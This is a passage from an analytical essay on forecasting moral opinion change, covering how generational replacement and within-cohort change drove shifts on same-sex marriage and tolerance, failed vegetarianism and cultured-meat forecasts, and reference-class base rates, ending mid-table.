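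Some people at the time used the age gap to predict where opinion was heading. In June 2009 the political scientist Jeffrey Lax posted estimates of support for same-sex marriage by state and age group, made with Justin Phillips, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. By these estimates, no state would have allowed same-sex marriage if only people aged 65 and over had decided, and 38 would have if only people under 30 had. Through replacement alone, the whole adult population would have come to resemble the under-30s of 2009 only after everyone older had died, which takes about half a century. The under-30 estimates were a good guide to the direction of opinion, but the change took only seven years. Judging by PRRI's state surveys, about 38 states had majorities in favour by 2016.

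### How much of the rise came from replacement

Generational replacement alone does not explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage, because support also rose within generations. The Society Pages reports that in Pew's polls, support rose between 2003 and 2013 from 17 to 31 percent in the Silent Generation (born from 1928 to 1945) and from 51 to 70 percent among Millennials.

Kranjac and Wagmiller applied Firebaugh's method to a related question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, which the General Social Survey has asked for longer. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. Over the whole period, they attribute 27.2 points to intracohort change and 17.4 to replacement, but the relative size of the two contributions changed a great deal during that time. The yearly rates in the table are their totals for each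 period divided by its length in years.

| Period | Intracohort change (points) | Per year | Replacement (points) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 0.5 |

Generational replacement pushed opinion in the same direction throughout, at a nearly constant pace. The shift from two decades of near-stability to one of the fastest changes on record came from change within cohorts, which went from slightly negative to strongly positive.

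A forecast based on generational replacement alone would have been far too low. In 1990, 13.6 percent of Americans gave the accepting answer. Adding replacement at its earlier rate gives 21 percent for 2018, but the actual figure was 58.3 percent. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much replacement would contribute after 1991 would have predicted only about 27 percent.

Researchers using other methods have reached similar results. Keleher and Smith (2008), in *Explaining the Growing Support for Gay and Lesbian Equality Since 1990*, studied the fall in the share of Americans who called same-sex relations "always wrong", from 75 percent in 1991 to 57 percent in 2004. They reweighted the 2004 respondents so that each cohort counted for as much as it had in 1991, which removes the effect of replacement. With that change, the 2004 share was 62 percent. Replacement had therefore produced about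 5 points of the 18-point fall, and the remaining 13 had other causes.

The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the increase in support for same-sex marriage to generational replacement. The think tank Third Way analysed 98 surveys and put the share at a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Changed minds, not young voters, boost same-sex marriage support* (2012). In March 2013, Nate Silver attributed "perhaps about half" of the increase to generational turnover, as quoted by a commenter on Box Turtle Bulletin.

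Estimates that replacement accounts for a quarter or a half of the change mostly agree when converted to points per year. In Third Way's *The Big Shift*, support rises 16 points between 2004 and 2011, and a quarter of that is about 0.6 points a year. Half of the 1.5 points a year that Silver assumed in 2013 is 0.75. Keleher and Smith's 5 points over 13 years come to 0.4. All three are below the limit of 0.8 and near the 0.5 that the actual age gap implies. The estimated shares differ partly because the total change differs between periods and surveys.

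Kranjac and Wagmiller also checked how much cohorts differ because they contain different kinds of people. When they controlled for education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, their estimate of the effect of replacement over the whole period fell by 46 percent. Nearly half of the effect therefore seems to come from changes such as longer schooling and lower religious attendance. Forecasters could use this because schooling and religious attendance have trends of their own. If those trends level off, some of the gap between cohorts should stop growing too.

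### Stouffer's forecast of 1955

All of these decompositions describe past change. There are fewer published forecasts based on generational replacement that were checked with the same questions a generation later. The best example concerns tolerance of unpopular opinions. In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed 4,933 Americans about Communists, atheists and socialists. He asked, for instance, whether an admitted Communist should be free to give a speech in the respondent's community or to teach in a college, and whether the public library should remove a book by someone "against all churches and religion".

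Stouffer found that the young were more tolerant than the old, and the educated more tolerant than the uneducated. The young were also much better educated, so he thought that, if external conditions stayed the same, they would probably be more tolerant in old age than their elders were in 1954. But among people with the same schooling, the older ones were less tolerant, which suggested to him that the young might lose some of their tolerance as they aged.

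The General Social Survey repeated the questions in 1972 and 1973. In 1975, James Davis used six of them to test the forecast in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*. By the time of the repeat surveys, 42 percent of adults had been too young for Stouffer's survey, a turnover of about 2.3 percent a year, slightly faster than the 2 percent assumed above.

On average, the share of tolerant answers had gone from 25 to 55 percent. Davis's model, which ignores differences between groups that could be due to chance, accounts for 23 points of the increase:

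| Source of the increase | Points | Did Stouffer predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer cohorts had more schooling | 4 | Yes |
| Newer cohorts were more tolerant at the same level of schooling | 5 | Not explicitly, but it fits his reasoning |
| More people went to college than the change in cohorts explains | 1 | No, but it doesn't contradict him |
| People of the same cohort and schooling became more tolerant | 13 | No, he expected a decrease |

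Davis credits Stouffer with about 10 of the 23 points and calls the other 13 a false prediction. This describes the mechanism fairly but gives Stouffer too little credit. His main claim was about how the young people of 1954 would compare with the older people of 1954, and it can be tested directly with Davis's figures. In 1954, people aged 40 to 59 gave the tolerant answer 24 percent of the time. The people who had reached that age by the early 1970s gave it 31 percent of the time in 1954 and 50 percent of the time in the early 1970s. Stouffer was right that they would be more tolerant than their elders, but wrong to think that they might become less tolerant than they had been.

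He also specified "if external conditions are unchanged", and one could argue that they had changed, since the Cold War had eased. Davis found this explanation weak because tolerance of atheists had grown about as much as tolerance of Communists.

A harder criticism is that Stouffer didn't forecast how much tolerance would change. Replacement and education pushed it up and ageing supposedly pushed it down, and Davis points out that nobody could have told from this whether the average would rise or fall. If Stouffer had ignored ageing and estimated the effect of replacement alone, 9 points in 18 and a half years, or 0.5 a year, would have been about right. The speed ratio against Davis's 23 points would have been 0.4.

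### The same question, half a century later

One of Stouffer's survey questions was whether to remove a Communist's book from the public library. The share who opposed removal rose from 29 percent in 1954 to 58 percent in 1972–73, or about 1.6 points a year. At that rate, everyone would have opposed removal by about 2000.

Then people mostly stopped changing their minds. The Economist reports that 42 percent of Americans wanted such books removed from libraries in 1972, and about a quarter did 47 years later. Opinion within each cohort hardly changed over that period. The average fell because people born before 1928, 55 percent of whom had favoured removal, went from 49 percent of the sample to zero.

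A forecast based on generational replacement would have been very accurate here. In 1972, only 25 percent of people aged 26 or under wanted the books removed. A forecaster who assumed that nobody would change their mind, and that later cohorts would answer as the youngest adults did then, would have predicted a figure very close to 25 percent, which is what happened.

The Economist chose this example because it is extreme, but replacement mattered more than changed minds on six of the eight questions the magazine examined. On average, replacement's effect was about twice as large. The two exceptions were same-sex marriage and the legalisation of marijuana. So replacement is a decent model for many opinions, but it failed badly on same-sex marriage, the issue that first made people interested in forecasting moral change.

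The library question also gives a reason not to sort opinions into those that change by replacement and those that change by persuasion. Between 1954 and 1972 tolerance grew largely because people changed their minds, but after 1972 the change on one of the same questions came almost entirely from replacement. The split between persuasion and replacement in one period may therefore not hold in the next.

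### Two forecasts from the same surveys

A commenter on Lax's post on Gelman's blog mocked the approach, writing that people under 30 also supported school vouchers, "so those are inevitable too, right?" Another expected young people to come round to traditional marriage once they married. Both were suggesting that the age gap might be an age effect, meaning that the young might not keep their views as they got older. Firebaugh's method can't rule this out, and a little algebra shows why.

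Suppose opinion depends on age, on the survey year and on birth year, with strengths $a$, $p$ and $c$. Since age is just the survey year minus the birth year, the equation collapses:

$$a \times \text{age} + p \times \text{year} + c \times \text{birth year} = (a + p) \times \text{year} + (c - a) \times \text{birth year}$$

We can estimate only the two sums in brackets from the surveys, so many combinations of $a$, $p$ and $c$ fit the data equally well. As Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge, the method's estimate of intracohort change therefore mixes period and age effects, and its estimate of replacement mixes cohort and age effects.

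Two invented countries show why this matters for forecasting. In both, each later birth year adds 0.5 points of support, so 20-year-olds are 20 points more accepting than 60-year-olds. Each birth cohort gives the same answers for life, and the average in both countries rises 5 points a decade.

In the first country this is a pure cohort effect ($c = 0.5$, and the others are zero). In the second there is no cohort effect. Ageing makes people less accepting by 0.5 points a year, but events make everyone more accepting by the same amount, so the two cancel out ($a = -0.5$ and $p = 0.5$).

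No survey could tell these countries apart. If events stopped pushing opinion in either direction, support would keep rising in the first country for as long as later cohorts continued to differ from earlier ones. In the second, support would stop rising immediately, because each generation would then grow less accepting with age and end up where its parents were.

If the period effect continued forever, the two countries would keep looking alike and the forecaster could ignore the problem. The problem matters when the forecaster wants to predict what will happen without further events, which is what forecasts from replacement are meant to do.

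Knowledge from outside the surveys can help where more data can't. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes how researchers can set bounds on the effects instead of settling on a single answer. In the invented example, a researcher might assume that ageing lowers acceptance by between 0 and 0.2 points a year. The cohort effect must then lie between 0.3 and 0.5 points per birth year, and replacement alone should add between 3 and 5 points a decade. That range is a usable forecast, and it shows how much the answer depends on the assumption.

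The case against an age effect is fairly good for views of same-sex relations. Keleher and Smith followed each cohort through the surveys to see whether it drifted toward the opinions of its elders. Among people born between 1965 and 1973, 71 percent said in 1991 that such relations were always wrong, 60 percent said so in 1993, and just over half did in 2000. They moved away from their parents' views as they got older. Ageing might still have slowed this change a little, but it clearly wasn't the main influence.

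The earlier period is less clear. Between 1973 and 1991, people of the same birth years became somewhat less accepting, which Kranjac and Wagmiller describe as cohorts becoming less tolerant with age. But the same people became more accepting after 1991 as they continued to age. Rosenfeld dates the turn to 1992 and finds it in all birth cohorts. A steady age effect can't explain a change of direction in all cohorts at once, so at least some of the earlier decline, and perhaps all, was probably a period effect.

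True age effects on opinion seem to be uncommon. Keleher and Smith cite a 1992 study by Mayer, who searched a wide range of American opinion data and found such effects in only three sets of questions, on income tax, welfare and premarital sex. In each case, people's circumstances change with age in ways directly relevant to the question. For example, incomes rise until retirement and then fall, and opposition to income tax follows the same path. This suggests asking of any age gap, including those in vegetarianism and in views of AI, whether growing older changes what a person stands to gain or lose.

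### When replacement runs out

Even a true cohort effect moves the average only while the people coming of age differ from those who are dying. Suppose that 70 percent of newcomers always accept a practice, and that 2 percent of adults are replaced each year. When acceptance among the dying is 30 percent, replacement adds 0.8 points a year. Decades later, when acceptance among the dying has reached 60 percent, it adds only 0.2 points a year, and the average eventually levels off at 70 percent. A forecast for 50 years ahead therefore depends mostly on a guess about the views of people who haven't been born.

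Opinion can also stall while the gap between cohorts remains, if people change their minds in the other direction. This may have happened with American views on gender roles. Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman reported in 2011 that these views had grown steadily more egalitarian for about two decades but had changed little since the mid-1990s. Replacement explained about half of the earlier rise, so a forecaster in 1994 could reasonably have expected the average to keep rising at about half the earlier rate even if nobody changed their mind. But the average barely moved, and differences between cohorts did not explain the stall very well.

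Support for same-sex marriage fell 6 points in Gallup's polls between 2022 and 2026. If generational replacement was still adding about 0.5 points a year, it added 2 points over that period, which implies that support fell by about 8 points among people of the same birth years. This assumes that new adults are still more supportive than old people by as wide a margin as before. Neither this case nor the period from 1973 to 1991 supports the idea that replacement guarantees a minimum amount of progress.

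### Settled adults and changed minds

Decompositions compare different samples of people from the same cohorts. To see whether individuals change their minds, researchers need a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times between 2006 and 2014, to test two views of how adults hold opinions. One view is that people update their opinions as they encounter new information. The other is that people settle into their opinions early in life, and later changes in their answers are mostly temporary.

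Three interviews with the same people are enough to distinguish real changes of mind from temporary ones. Suppose some people answer "no" the first time and "yes" the second. If they have really changed their minds, their third answer should usually be "yes". If their opinion is settled and one of the answers reflected a passing mood or a slip, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. Across more than 180 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found that the answers mostly fitted the second pattern. As Kranjac and Wagmiller summarise the result, most change in the population therefore comes from cohort turnover, but attitudes toward gays and lesbians are an important exception.

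Another panel seems at first to count against the exception. Pacific Standard's *A Country Is Moving, Its People Not So Much* describes a survey that asked the same people about a restrictive definition of marriage in 2006 and again some years later. Of those who had rejected the definition in 2006, 28 percent later accepted it. About two thirds of those who had been undecided took a side, and they favoured same-sex marriage by a little under two to one. People changed their minds in every direction, but the overall percentages stayed the same.

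A panel contains no new adults, so taken at face value, the panel's flat average would mean that all of the change came from replacement. That can't be true for the country as a whole. By Burge's figures, support rose nearly 17 points between 2004 and 2010, or 2.8 points a year, which is faster than replacement could produce however large the gap between generations. The panel's question or its particular members may have been unusual. The panel is still good evidence that people's answers change a lot while the average stays about the same, which is the pattern we would expect if opinions were settled in Kiley and Vaisey's sense.

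Most adults have settled opinions, but a small share changing their minds each year was enough to produce most of the change on same-sex marriage. Between 2002 and 2018, acceptance of same-sex relations rose within cohorts by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year, which required a net 13 people in every thousand to become accepting each year. Over the 16 years, that is about one person in five, and the other four could have kept the same opinion throughout. In Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds* (2013), 14 percent of Americans said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage. People's memories of their past opinions are unreliable, but the figure is roughly in line with that estimate.

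Older people changed their minds too. The Economist finds that support for same-sex marriage rose by roughly 30 points within each generation after 2004, and that in the oldest it rose from 20 to 49 percent. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), who examined 25 General Social Surveys from 1972 to 2004, consider it a stereotype that older people's attitudes are inflexible.

It is therefore sensible to assume by default that adults' opinions are settled. On most questions, a forecast based on generational replacement will predict slow change and be roughly right. The largest errors occur on the exceptions, which are hard to spot beforehand. By 1990, for example, the General Social Survey had 17 years of data on attitudes toward same-sex relations. The data showed that each new cohort was a little more accepting than the last, while existing cohorts had, if anything, become slightly less accepting.

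## Forecasting from early adopters and markets: vegetarianism and the end of meat

Instead of starting from the answers of a whole population, as trend lines and generational replacement do, forecasters can look at the few people who have already changed, or at the products those people buy, and assume that everyone else will follow. For decades they have used this method to predict that people would stop eating meat. Most of these forecasts bear on moral opinion only indirectly, because they are about what people will eat or buy, and people also change their diets for health or to save money.

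### Growth from a tiny base

Realeat, a British vegetarian food company, paid for regular surveys of how many people had given up meat. Faunalytics' *Vegetarian Varieties, Conversions, Motives And Careers* summarises the 1990 survey, in which 3.7 percent of 4,162 respondents were vegetarian or vegan. That was 76 percent more than in 1984, but the share had risen only from about 2.1 percent, or by less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

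A forecaster in 1990 could have extended this trend as linear growth of 0.27 percentage points a year or compound growth of nearly 10 percent a year. For comparison, the press release for Realeat's mid-1990s survey implies a figure of 4.3 percent for 1993. Meat Free Monday (2016), a campaign for one meatless day a week, publicised research estimating that 12 percent of Britons were vegetarian in 2016.

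| Year | No change | Straight line | Compound growth | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 2016 | 3.7 | 11 | 43 | 12 |

Whether growth is assumed to be linear or compound hardly matters over three years, but over 26 years, compounding a rise of 1.6 points produces a forecast that 43 percent of Britons would be vegetarian. The linear forecast was close to the 2016 figure, although that figure comes from different research and the match may be partly luck.

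The 2016 research also included a forecast that a quarter of Britons would be vegetarian by 2041, fifteen years from now, based on the rise from 6 percent in 1991 to its own figure of 12 percent. A straight line through those two figures reaches only 18 percent by then, so the forecast assumes that the share will double again.

Even the starting figure of 6 percent is doubtful. *Is the future meatless?*, a leading article in The Independent from the early 1990s, compared it with other surveys, quoted by the Meat and Livestock Commission, that found about 3 percent. The figures probably differ partly because the surveys counted different people as vegetarian. In 1997 a minister told Parliament that about 2 percent of people in Great Britain were vegetarian and another 3 percent considered themselves vegetarian but ate fish (Hansard, 1997).

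Realeat's sales director, Graham Keen, made a bolder forecast in the mid-1990s. He said that nearly 5 million people had stopped eating meat since 1984 and that "at the current rate of growth" the figure could be 15 million in ten years. But another 5 million over the next decade would have made only 10 million, so reaching 15 million required faster growth. The 5 million must have included people who had given up only red meat, since Realeat's own figure for vegetarians, 4.5 percent, comes to about 2.5 million. This makes the forecast hard to score exactly, but it was probably much too high, because even 12 percent of Britons in 2016 is only about 8 million people.

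### Counting converts but not leavers

Counting how many people join a small group can also make its growth look unstoppable. In the early 1990s a survey for the Vegetarian Society found that 28,000 Britons became vegetarian every week. A Gallup survey put the number at 2,000, and a later Realeat survey put it at more than 5,000. The Independent reported all three, the last in *8 million Britons eat their greens*. Over ten years, the highest figure would add nearly 15 million vegetarians and the lowest about 1 million.

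The Vegetarian Society's own totals don't fit its figure of 28,000 converts a week. They rose from 1.5 million in 1985 to 3.6 million in the early 1990s, a gain of only about 6,000 a week. If 28,000 people were converting each week, others giving up the diet must have offset roughly four out of five of them.

When numbers are stable, the share of people on a diet depends on both how many start it and how long they keep to it:

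$$\text{share on the diet} = \text{share starting each year} \times \text{average years they keep to it}$$

Suppose 1 percent of adults become vegetarian each year and stay vegetarian for four years on average. The share of vegetarians will settle at 4 percent, even though surveys will keep finding new converts. A forecaster who counts the converts but not the people who quit will wrongly predict that the share will keep growing.

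Some evidence suggests that many people give up vegetarianism. Faunalytics' *MORI Survey On Vegetarian Population* summarises a 1989 poll of the United Kingdom in which 3 percent were vegetarian and another 2 percent had been in the past, or two former vegetarians for every three current ones. These figures don't show how long people stayed vegetarian, and some who tried the diet briefly may have forgotten or not bothered to mention it.

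### An age gap that disappeared

The longest comparable series comes from the United States, where Gallup has asked people five times whether they consider themselves vegetarian. Gallup (2023) gives all the results. The age patterns in the table come from Gallup's *In U.S., 5% Consider Themselves Vegetarians* (2012), Gallup (2018) and, for 2023, The Takeout's *Vegetarians Are Still Vastly Outnumbered In America* (2023).

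| Year | Vegetarian (%) | Vegan (%) | Vegetarians by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 6 | not asked | |
| 2001 | 6 | not asked | |
| 2012 | 5 | 2 | Slightly more common among older adults |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 | 7–8% under 50, 2–3% from 50 up |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 4–5% in every age group |

A forecast made in 1999 of no change in the share of vegetarians was never off by more than 2 points in 24 years. The polls are small, but they measure this share more precisely than Gallup's published margin of plus or minus 4 points suggests. That margin is a maximum, which applies to shares near 50 percent. For a share near 5 percent in a poll of a thousand people, the margin is closer to 2 points. The series therefore can't show whether vegetarianism declined from 6 to 4 percent, but it makes a doubling very unlikely.

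In 2018, adults under 50 were about three times as likely to be vegetarian as older adults, so a forecaster relying on generational replacement could have expected the national share to rise slowly to 7 or 8 percent. If 2 percent of adults are replaced each year, and the vegetarian share is 5 points higher among those entering the adult population than among those leaving it, the national share rises by 0.1 points a year. That would add half a point by 2023, too small a change for a poll of a thousand people to detect.

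The total of 4 percent in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecast was right. The age figures are better evidence, because the forecast depended on young adults remaining more likely than older adults to be vegetarian, and by 2023 that gap had disappeared.

The age gap in Gallup's 2018 poll was no basis for a forecast, whether or not it was real. In that poll, 8 percent of 210 people aged 18 to 34 called themselves vegetarian, compared with 2 percent of 522 people aged 55 and over. The margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 4 points, or 5 after a rough allowance for Gallup's weighting, so chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation. But in 2012 there was a small difference in the opposite direction, and anyone who checks age, income, race, region and politics in every poll will sometimes find a large gap by luck. It is also possible that the gap was real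 and that many of the young vegetarians of 2018 were eating meat again five years later.

The Economist also expected young people to lead the change. It named 2019 "The Year of the Vegan" and wrote that "where millennials lead, business and governments will follow", according to *Why capitalism is becoming vegan* (Gilbert, 2019). The forecast names no quantity, so it can't be scored properly. But in Gallup's next poll, veganism was at 1 percent, down from 3 percent, and age groups no longer differed in their rates of vegetarianism.

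### Surveys that found growth

Some surveys' results differ from Gallup's. Norwood and Bir (2022), in *One in ten Americans say they don't eat meat*, surveyed 930 Americans online and found that about 10 percent considered themselves vegan or vegetarian. A monthly survey run from Kansas State University also found about 10 percent in January 2022. Its predecessor, which used similar methods, had found about 5 percent between 2013 and 2017, so Norwood and Bir concluded that the share had doubled.

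Part of this comes from a difference in what the surveys count. Norwood and Bir write that the earlier 5 percent matched Gallup's 2018 poll. But Gallup's 5 percent covers only vegetarians, and most of its vegans had answered no to the vegetarian question. Adding them brings Gallup's 2018 figure to 7 or 8 percent, so the rise is smaller when vegans are counted in both sets of surveys. The same addition brings Gallup's 2023 figure to no more than 5 percent, half of what the online surveys found in 2022.

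Some of the remaining difference may come from how people answer. Gallup interviews people by telephone, and Faunalytics' *Is The Number Of Vegetarians On The Rise?* warns against reading a trend from polls that use different methods, because telephone and online surveys can give different results. Careless answers also inflate small shares. If one respondent in twenty answered yes or no at random, a poll would measure a true share of 5 percent as about 7 percent, because far more meat eaters than vegetarians would answer wrongly.

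Careless answering can't easily account for the doubling within the monthly series unless it became more common. A different organization took over the series between 2017 and 2022, so the sampling may have differed, but the series is still the best evidence for growth and shouldn't be dismissed.

A much larger body of data points the other way. In *The Aspirational Plate*, Faunalytics, a research organisation that serves animal advocates, pooled 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries for 2015 to 2025. Vegetarianism was flat. Veganism rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of growth in Europe, and there was no significant growth in North America. On average, 1.65 percent of Europeans claimed to be vegan. At 0.1 points a year, that share would take more than 80 years to reach 10 percent.

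The growth in the monthly series may therefore come from more people calling themselves vegetarian without giving up meat. Faunalytics found that 3.24 percent of North Americans claim to be vegetarian but only 0.75 percent go without meat entirely. In an earlier British survey, described in The Independent's *Veggies who can't resist the pleasures of the flesh*, 7 percent of adults called themselves vegetarian and 4 percent ate no meat. Norwood and Bir suggest that some meat eaters call themselves vegetarian because they eat so little meat that the word is the closest description, and others because they think it will sound virtuous.

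### Sales are not conversions

Forecasters who doubt what people say about their diets can look at what they buy. American sales of plant-based food grew by 8.1 percent in 2017 to more than $3.1 billion, according to Gallup, while the share of vegetarians was unchanged from 2012. Both can be true. If 5 people in 100 are vegetarian and 20 of the others start buying a plant-based burger once a week, sales rise quickly while the number of vegetarians stays the same.

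In the boldest market forecasts, substitutes would become so cheap and so good that meat eaters would switch without having to become vegetarian or change their views. *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030* (Tubb and Seba 2019), written for the think tank RethinkX, forecast that the number of cows in the United States would fall by half by 2030, leaving the cattle industry all but bankrupt.

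They assumed that substitutes would spread along an S-curve, with price determining when the steep part began. They expected substitutes for ground beef to match beef on price between 2021 and 2023. They thought a spiral would then start once substitutes had 10 to 15 percent of the market: demand for beef would fall, abattoirs would run below capacity, the cost of each remaining cow would rise, and higher prices would drive away more customers.

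The evidence for the curve was a set of earlier replacements. Coca-Cola and Pepsi switched their American soft drinks from sugar to high-fructose corn syrup between 1980 and 1984. Rennet, an enzyme used in making cheese, came from calves' stomachs until manufacturers learned to make its active ingredient by fermentation. American regulators approved that version in 1990, and by 2012 it was used in more than 90 percent of the country's cheese.

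These cases are poor guides to how people will respond to a substitute for steak, because a few companies made the decision in each one and most customers never noticed. Tubb and Seba recognise this difference, which is why they expected milk proteins and other ingredients to be replaced first. The larger problem is that they chose cases in which the new product succeeded. Tofu, seitan and Quorn, a meat substitute grown from fungus, had all been on sale for decades or longer without winning over many meat eaters. Tubb and Seba attribute that to taste and texture, and they may be right, but then their forecast depends on a judgement that the new products were finally good enough, and the curve is no evidence for that.

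Tubb and Seba's central forecast isn't due until 2030. The dates they gave for price parity with ground beef have passed without the collapse that parity was supposed to set off. They also expected the first meat grown from animal cells to go on sale in 2022, but a restaurant in Singapore sold some in December 2020, so that forecast was too cautious. They allow that the timing "may shift by a handful of years", so if a handful means five, nobody can call the 2030 forecast wrong before 2035.

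Tubb and Seba also forecast that people will stop tolerating the harm livestock farming does to animals, health and the climate once cheaper food exists. They argued that people tolerate this harm because they need cheap food. Moral opinion would therefore change after diet does, whereas most vegetarian campaigners expect the opposite. A fair test of the forecast would need substitutes that really are cheaper and better than meat.

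### A forecast at odds with its own numbers

In *How Will Cultured Meat and Meat Alternatives Disrupt the Agricultural and Food Industry?*, a report from the consultancy A.T. Kearney, Gerhardt, Ziemßen, Warschun and colleagues (2019) forecast that conventional meat would have 90 percent of the world market in 2025, 72 percent in 2030 and 40 percent in 2040. They called their method qualitative and relied on interviews with experts because they thought historical patterns did not apply.

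There was good reason in 2019 to doubt the forecast that plant-based alternatives would have 10 percent of the world meat market in 2025. Gerhardt and colleagues put sales of these alternatives at $4.6 billion in 2018, growing by 20 to 30 percent a year. Seven years of such growth gives between $16 billion and $29 billion, which is 1 to 2.5 percent of the $1,200 billion market they expected in 2025. To reach 10 percent, or $120 billion, sales had to grow by about 59 percent a year, about twice the highest rate they quoted. The forecast was therefore almost certainly wrong by a wide margin.

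Gerhardt and colleagues also wrote that the new technologies would provide around a third of the world's meat within ten years, although their own figure for 2030 was 28 percent. The World Economic Forum's *You will be eating replacement meats within 20 years. Here's why* (2019) repeated the claim to a wider audience. It also cited a YouGov finding that one in five members of the public expected a meat-free future.

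### Ninety predictions about cultured meat

Of all these subjects, cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, has the best-documented forecasting record. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) assembled 273 public predictions, most of which journalists at Mother Jones had already compiled. By January 2022 Dullaghan could judge 90 predictions about when cultured meat would be on the market. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too early. Someone who had answered "not by then" every time would have been right about 80 of the 90.

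The ten successes are less impressive than they seem. Three of the nine that Dullaghan lists said only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, so a longer delay could not have made them wrong. Another was a December 2020 announcement by Eat Just, the company behind the Singapore sale, that it would sell a chicken nugget that week. No prediction made more than seven years ahead was right.

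Scoring each prediction as right or wrong is harsh on near misses. In early 2019 Eat Just said its nugget would go on sale in Asia that year, but sales began about a year late. The scoring was also generous, because it counted two dishes of nuggets, sold at a loss in a private members' club, as cultured meat reaching the market. By October 2021 the club had stopped serving them because of production delays. The experts Gerhardt and colleagues consulted had expected the technology for large-scale production to be ready in 2021.

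Dullaghan warns that the sample is probably not representative. Most of the predictions came from cultured-meat companies, which have reasons to sound hopeful because they need to attract money and staff. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whose reaction appears under the post, suspected that people who thought the technology impossible or irrelevant had made no predictions. If so, the record is much better evidence of how far to trust enthusiasts with a product to sell than of how well a neutral forecaster could have done.

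Later forecasts have been more cautious. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* took its estimates from a panel of forecasters instead of the industry. Two evaluators in *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* think the panel was too cautious, though it will be a long time before anyone can tell. They criticise the panel's small size, the lack of discussion among its members and a unit error that probably lowered the estimates.

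### Concern without a change of diet

People may care a good deal more about animals than they used to without having changed their diets, because a vegetarian gives something up at nearly every meal. Most of the Americans who came to support same-sex marriage, by contrast, gave up nothing by doing so.

Votes on farming suggest that concern for animals is widespread. Californians voted in 2008 to ban the tightest cages and crates for hens, pigs and calves, and in 2018 they approved stricter rules, with about 63 percent in favour each time. A similar measure passed in Massachusetts in 2016 with about 78 percent. Most of the people who voted for these laws must have been meat eaters. The California votes are not evidence that concern grew, because support was about the same both times, although the second measure was stricter.

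Gallup's polls provide some evidence of growth. The share of Americans who said animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25 percent in 2008 to 32 percent in 2015. That is about one point a year, close to the pace of growth in support for same-sex marriage before 2004. But it is hard to know what respondents meant. Taken literally, their answer would rule out eating animals, and only about one American in twenty was vegetarian. Perhaps many of the non-vegetarians who gave this answer were expressing sympathy for animals in the strongest terms the poll offered, which required no sacrifice.

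Reports of eating less meat are not much more reliable. In 2020, according to The Takeout, 23 percent of Americans told Gallup that they had cut back over the past year, and some named animal welfare as a reason. But in the British survey of 1990, 43 percent said they were eating less meat than before or none, while the Meat and Livestock Commission reported that national consumption had held steady at 64 kilograms per person for 20 years. The commission was not a neutral source, but if its figure is even roughly right, either many of those people were mistaken about their own diets or others were eating enough extra meat to offset the reduction.

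Forecasts of vegetarianism failed mostly because they mistook interest, sympathy or a purchase for a lasting change in behaviour. Similarly, the small number of vegetarians doesn't prove that moral opinion about animals has stayed the same.

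## Reference classes: how fast moral opinions usually change

Support for same-sex marriage grew faster than many scholars expected, while vegetarianism hardly grew at all. A forecaster who has little or no trend to extend on a new moral question can count past cases to see which outcome is more common. A reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, and a base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within that set.

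Reference-class forecasting has three steps. The forecaster chooses comparable cases, looks at the whole spread of their outcomes, and then adjusts for whatever is special about the case in hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed the method in the 1970s, wanted the size of the adjustment to depend on how well such judgements had predicted results before:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + r \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{class average})$$

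Here $r$ is the correlation between past estimates and past results. In a hypothetical case, opinions in the reference class rose by an average of 3 points in ten years, but a forecaster who has studied the new issue expects a rise of 23. If $r$ is 0.3, the adjusted forecast is 3 + 0.3 × (23 − 3), or 9 points.

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing a reference class is hard because almost any issue belongs to several, and they can lead to very different forecasts.

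### How far most opinions move

The broadest class is every opinion that pollsters have measured more than once. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least twice since 1935. Opinion never moved by as much as 6 points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error, on 58 percent of them. On the rest, they found 556 significant changes, of which 44 percent were smaller than 10 points. Only 13 percent, or about 72 changes, were as big as 20 or 30 points, and those usually took many years. At most about 6 percent of the questions ever had a change that large.

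Some of these questions were asked again after only weeks or months, so the figures probably make opinion look more stable than it would over a decade. Still, Page and Shapiro reached the same conclusion in their 1992 book, *The Rational Public*, and other collections show the same pattern. Davis, who tested Stouffer's forecast about tolerance, reviewed 160 identically worded items from the General Social Survey of 1972 to 1977. About a quarter had clearly changed, and about half had changed too little to detect. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics* also finds that most survey variables in several countries changed little between the first and last wave.

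Page and Shapiro also argue that collective opinion changes "in predictable ways", because they could trace nearly all of the 556 changes to events, new information or gradual shifts in society. But they explained these changes after the fact, which doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the 72 large ones.

Rosenfeld gives the most useful base rates, because he measured the speed of change as well as its size. He used 483 attitudes from the General Social Survey and 187 from the American National Election Studies, a survey series that goes back to 1952 for these questions. He reduced each question to a share who approve and calculated two numbers:

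$$\text{extent of change} = |\text{share in last survey} - \text{share in first survey}|$$

$$\text{rate of change} = |\text{slope of the best straight line through all the surveys}|$$

Both measures ignore direction, so a fall counts the same as a rise. The table gives the rate in percentage points a year.

| | General Social Survey | Election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Median attitude | 0.24 | 0.27 |
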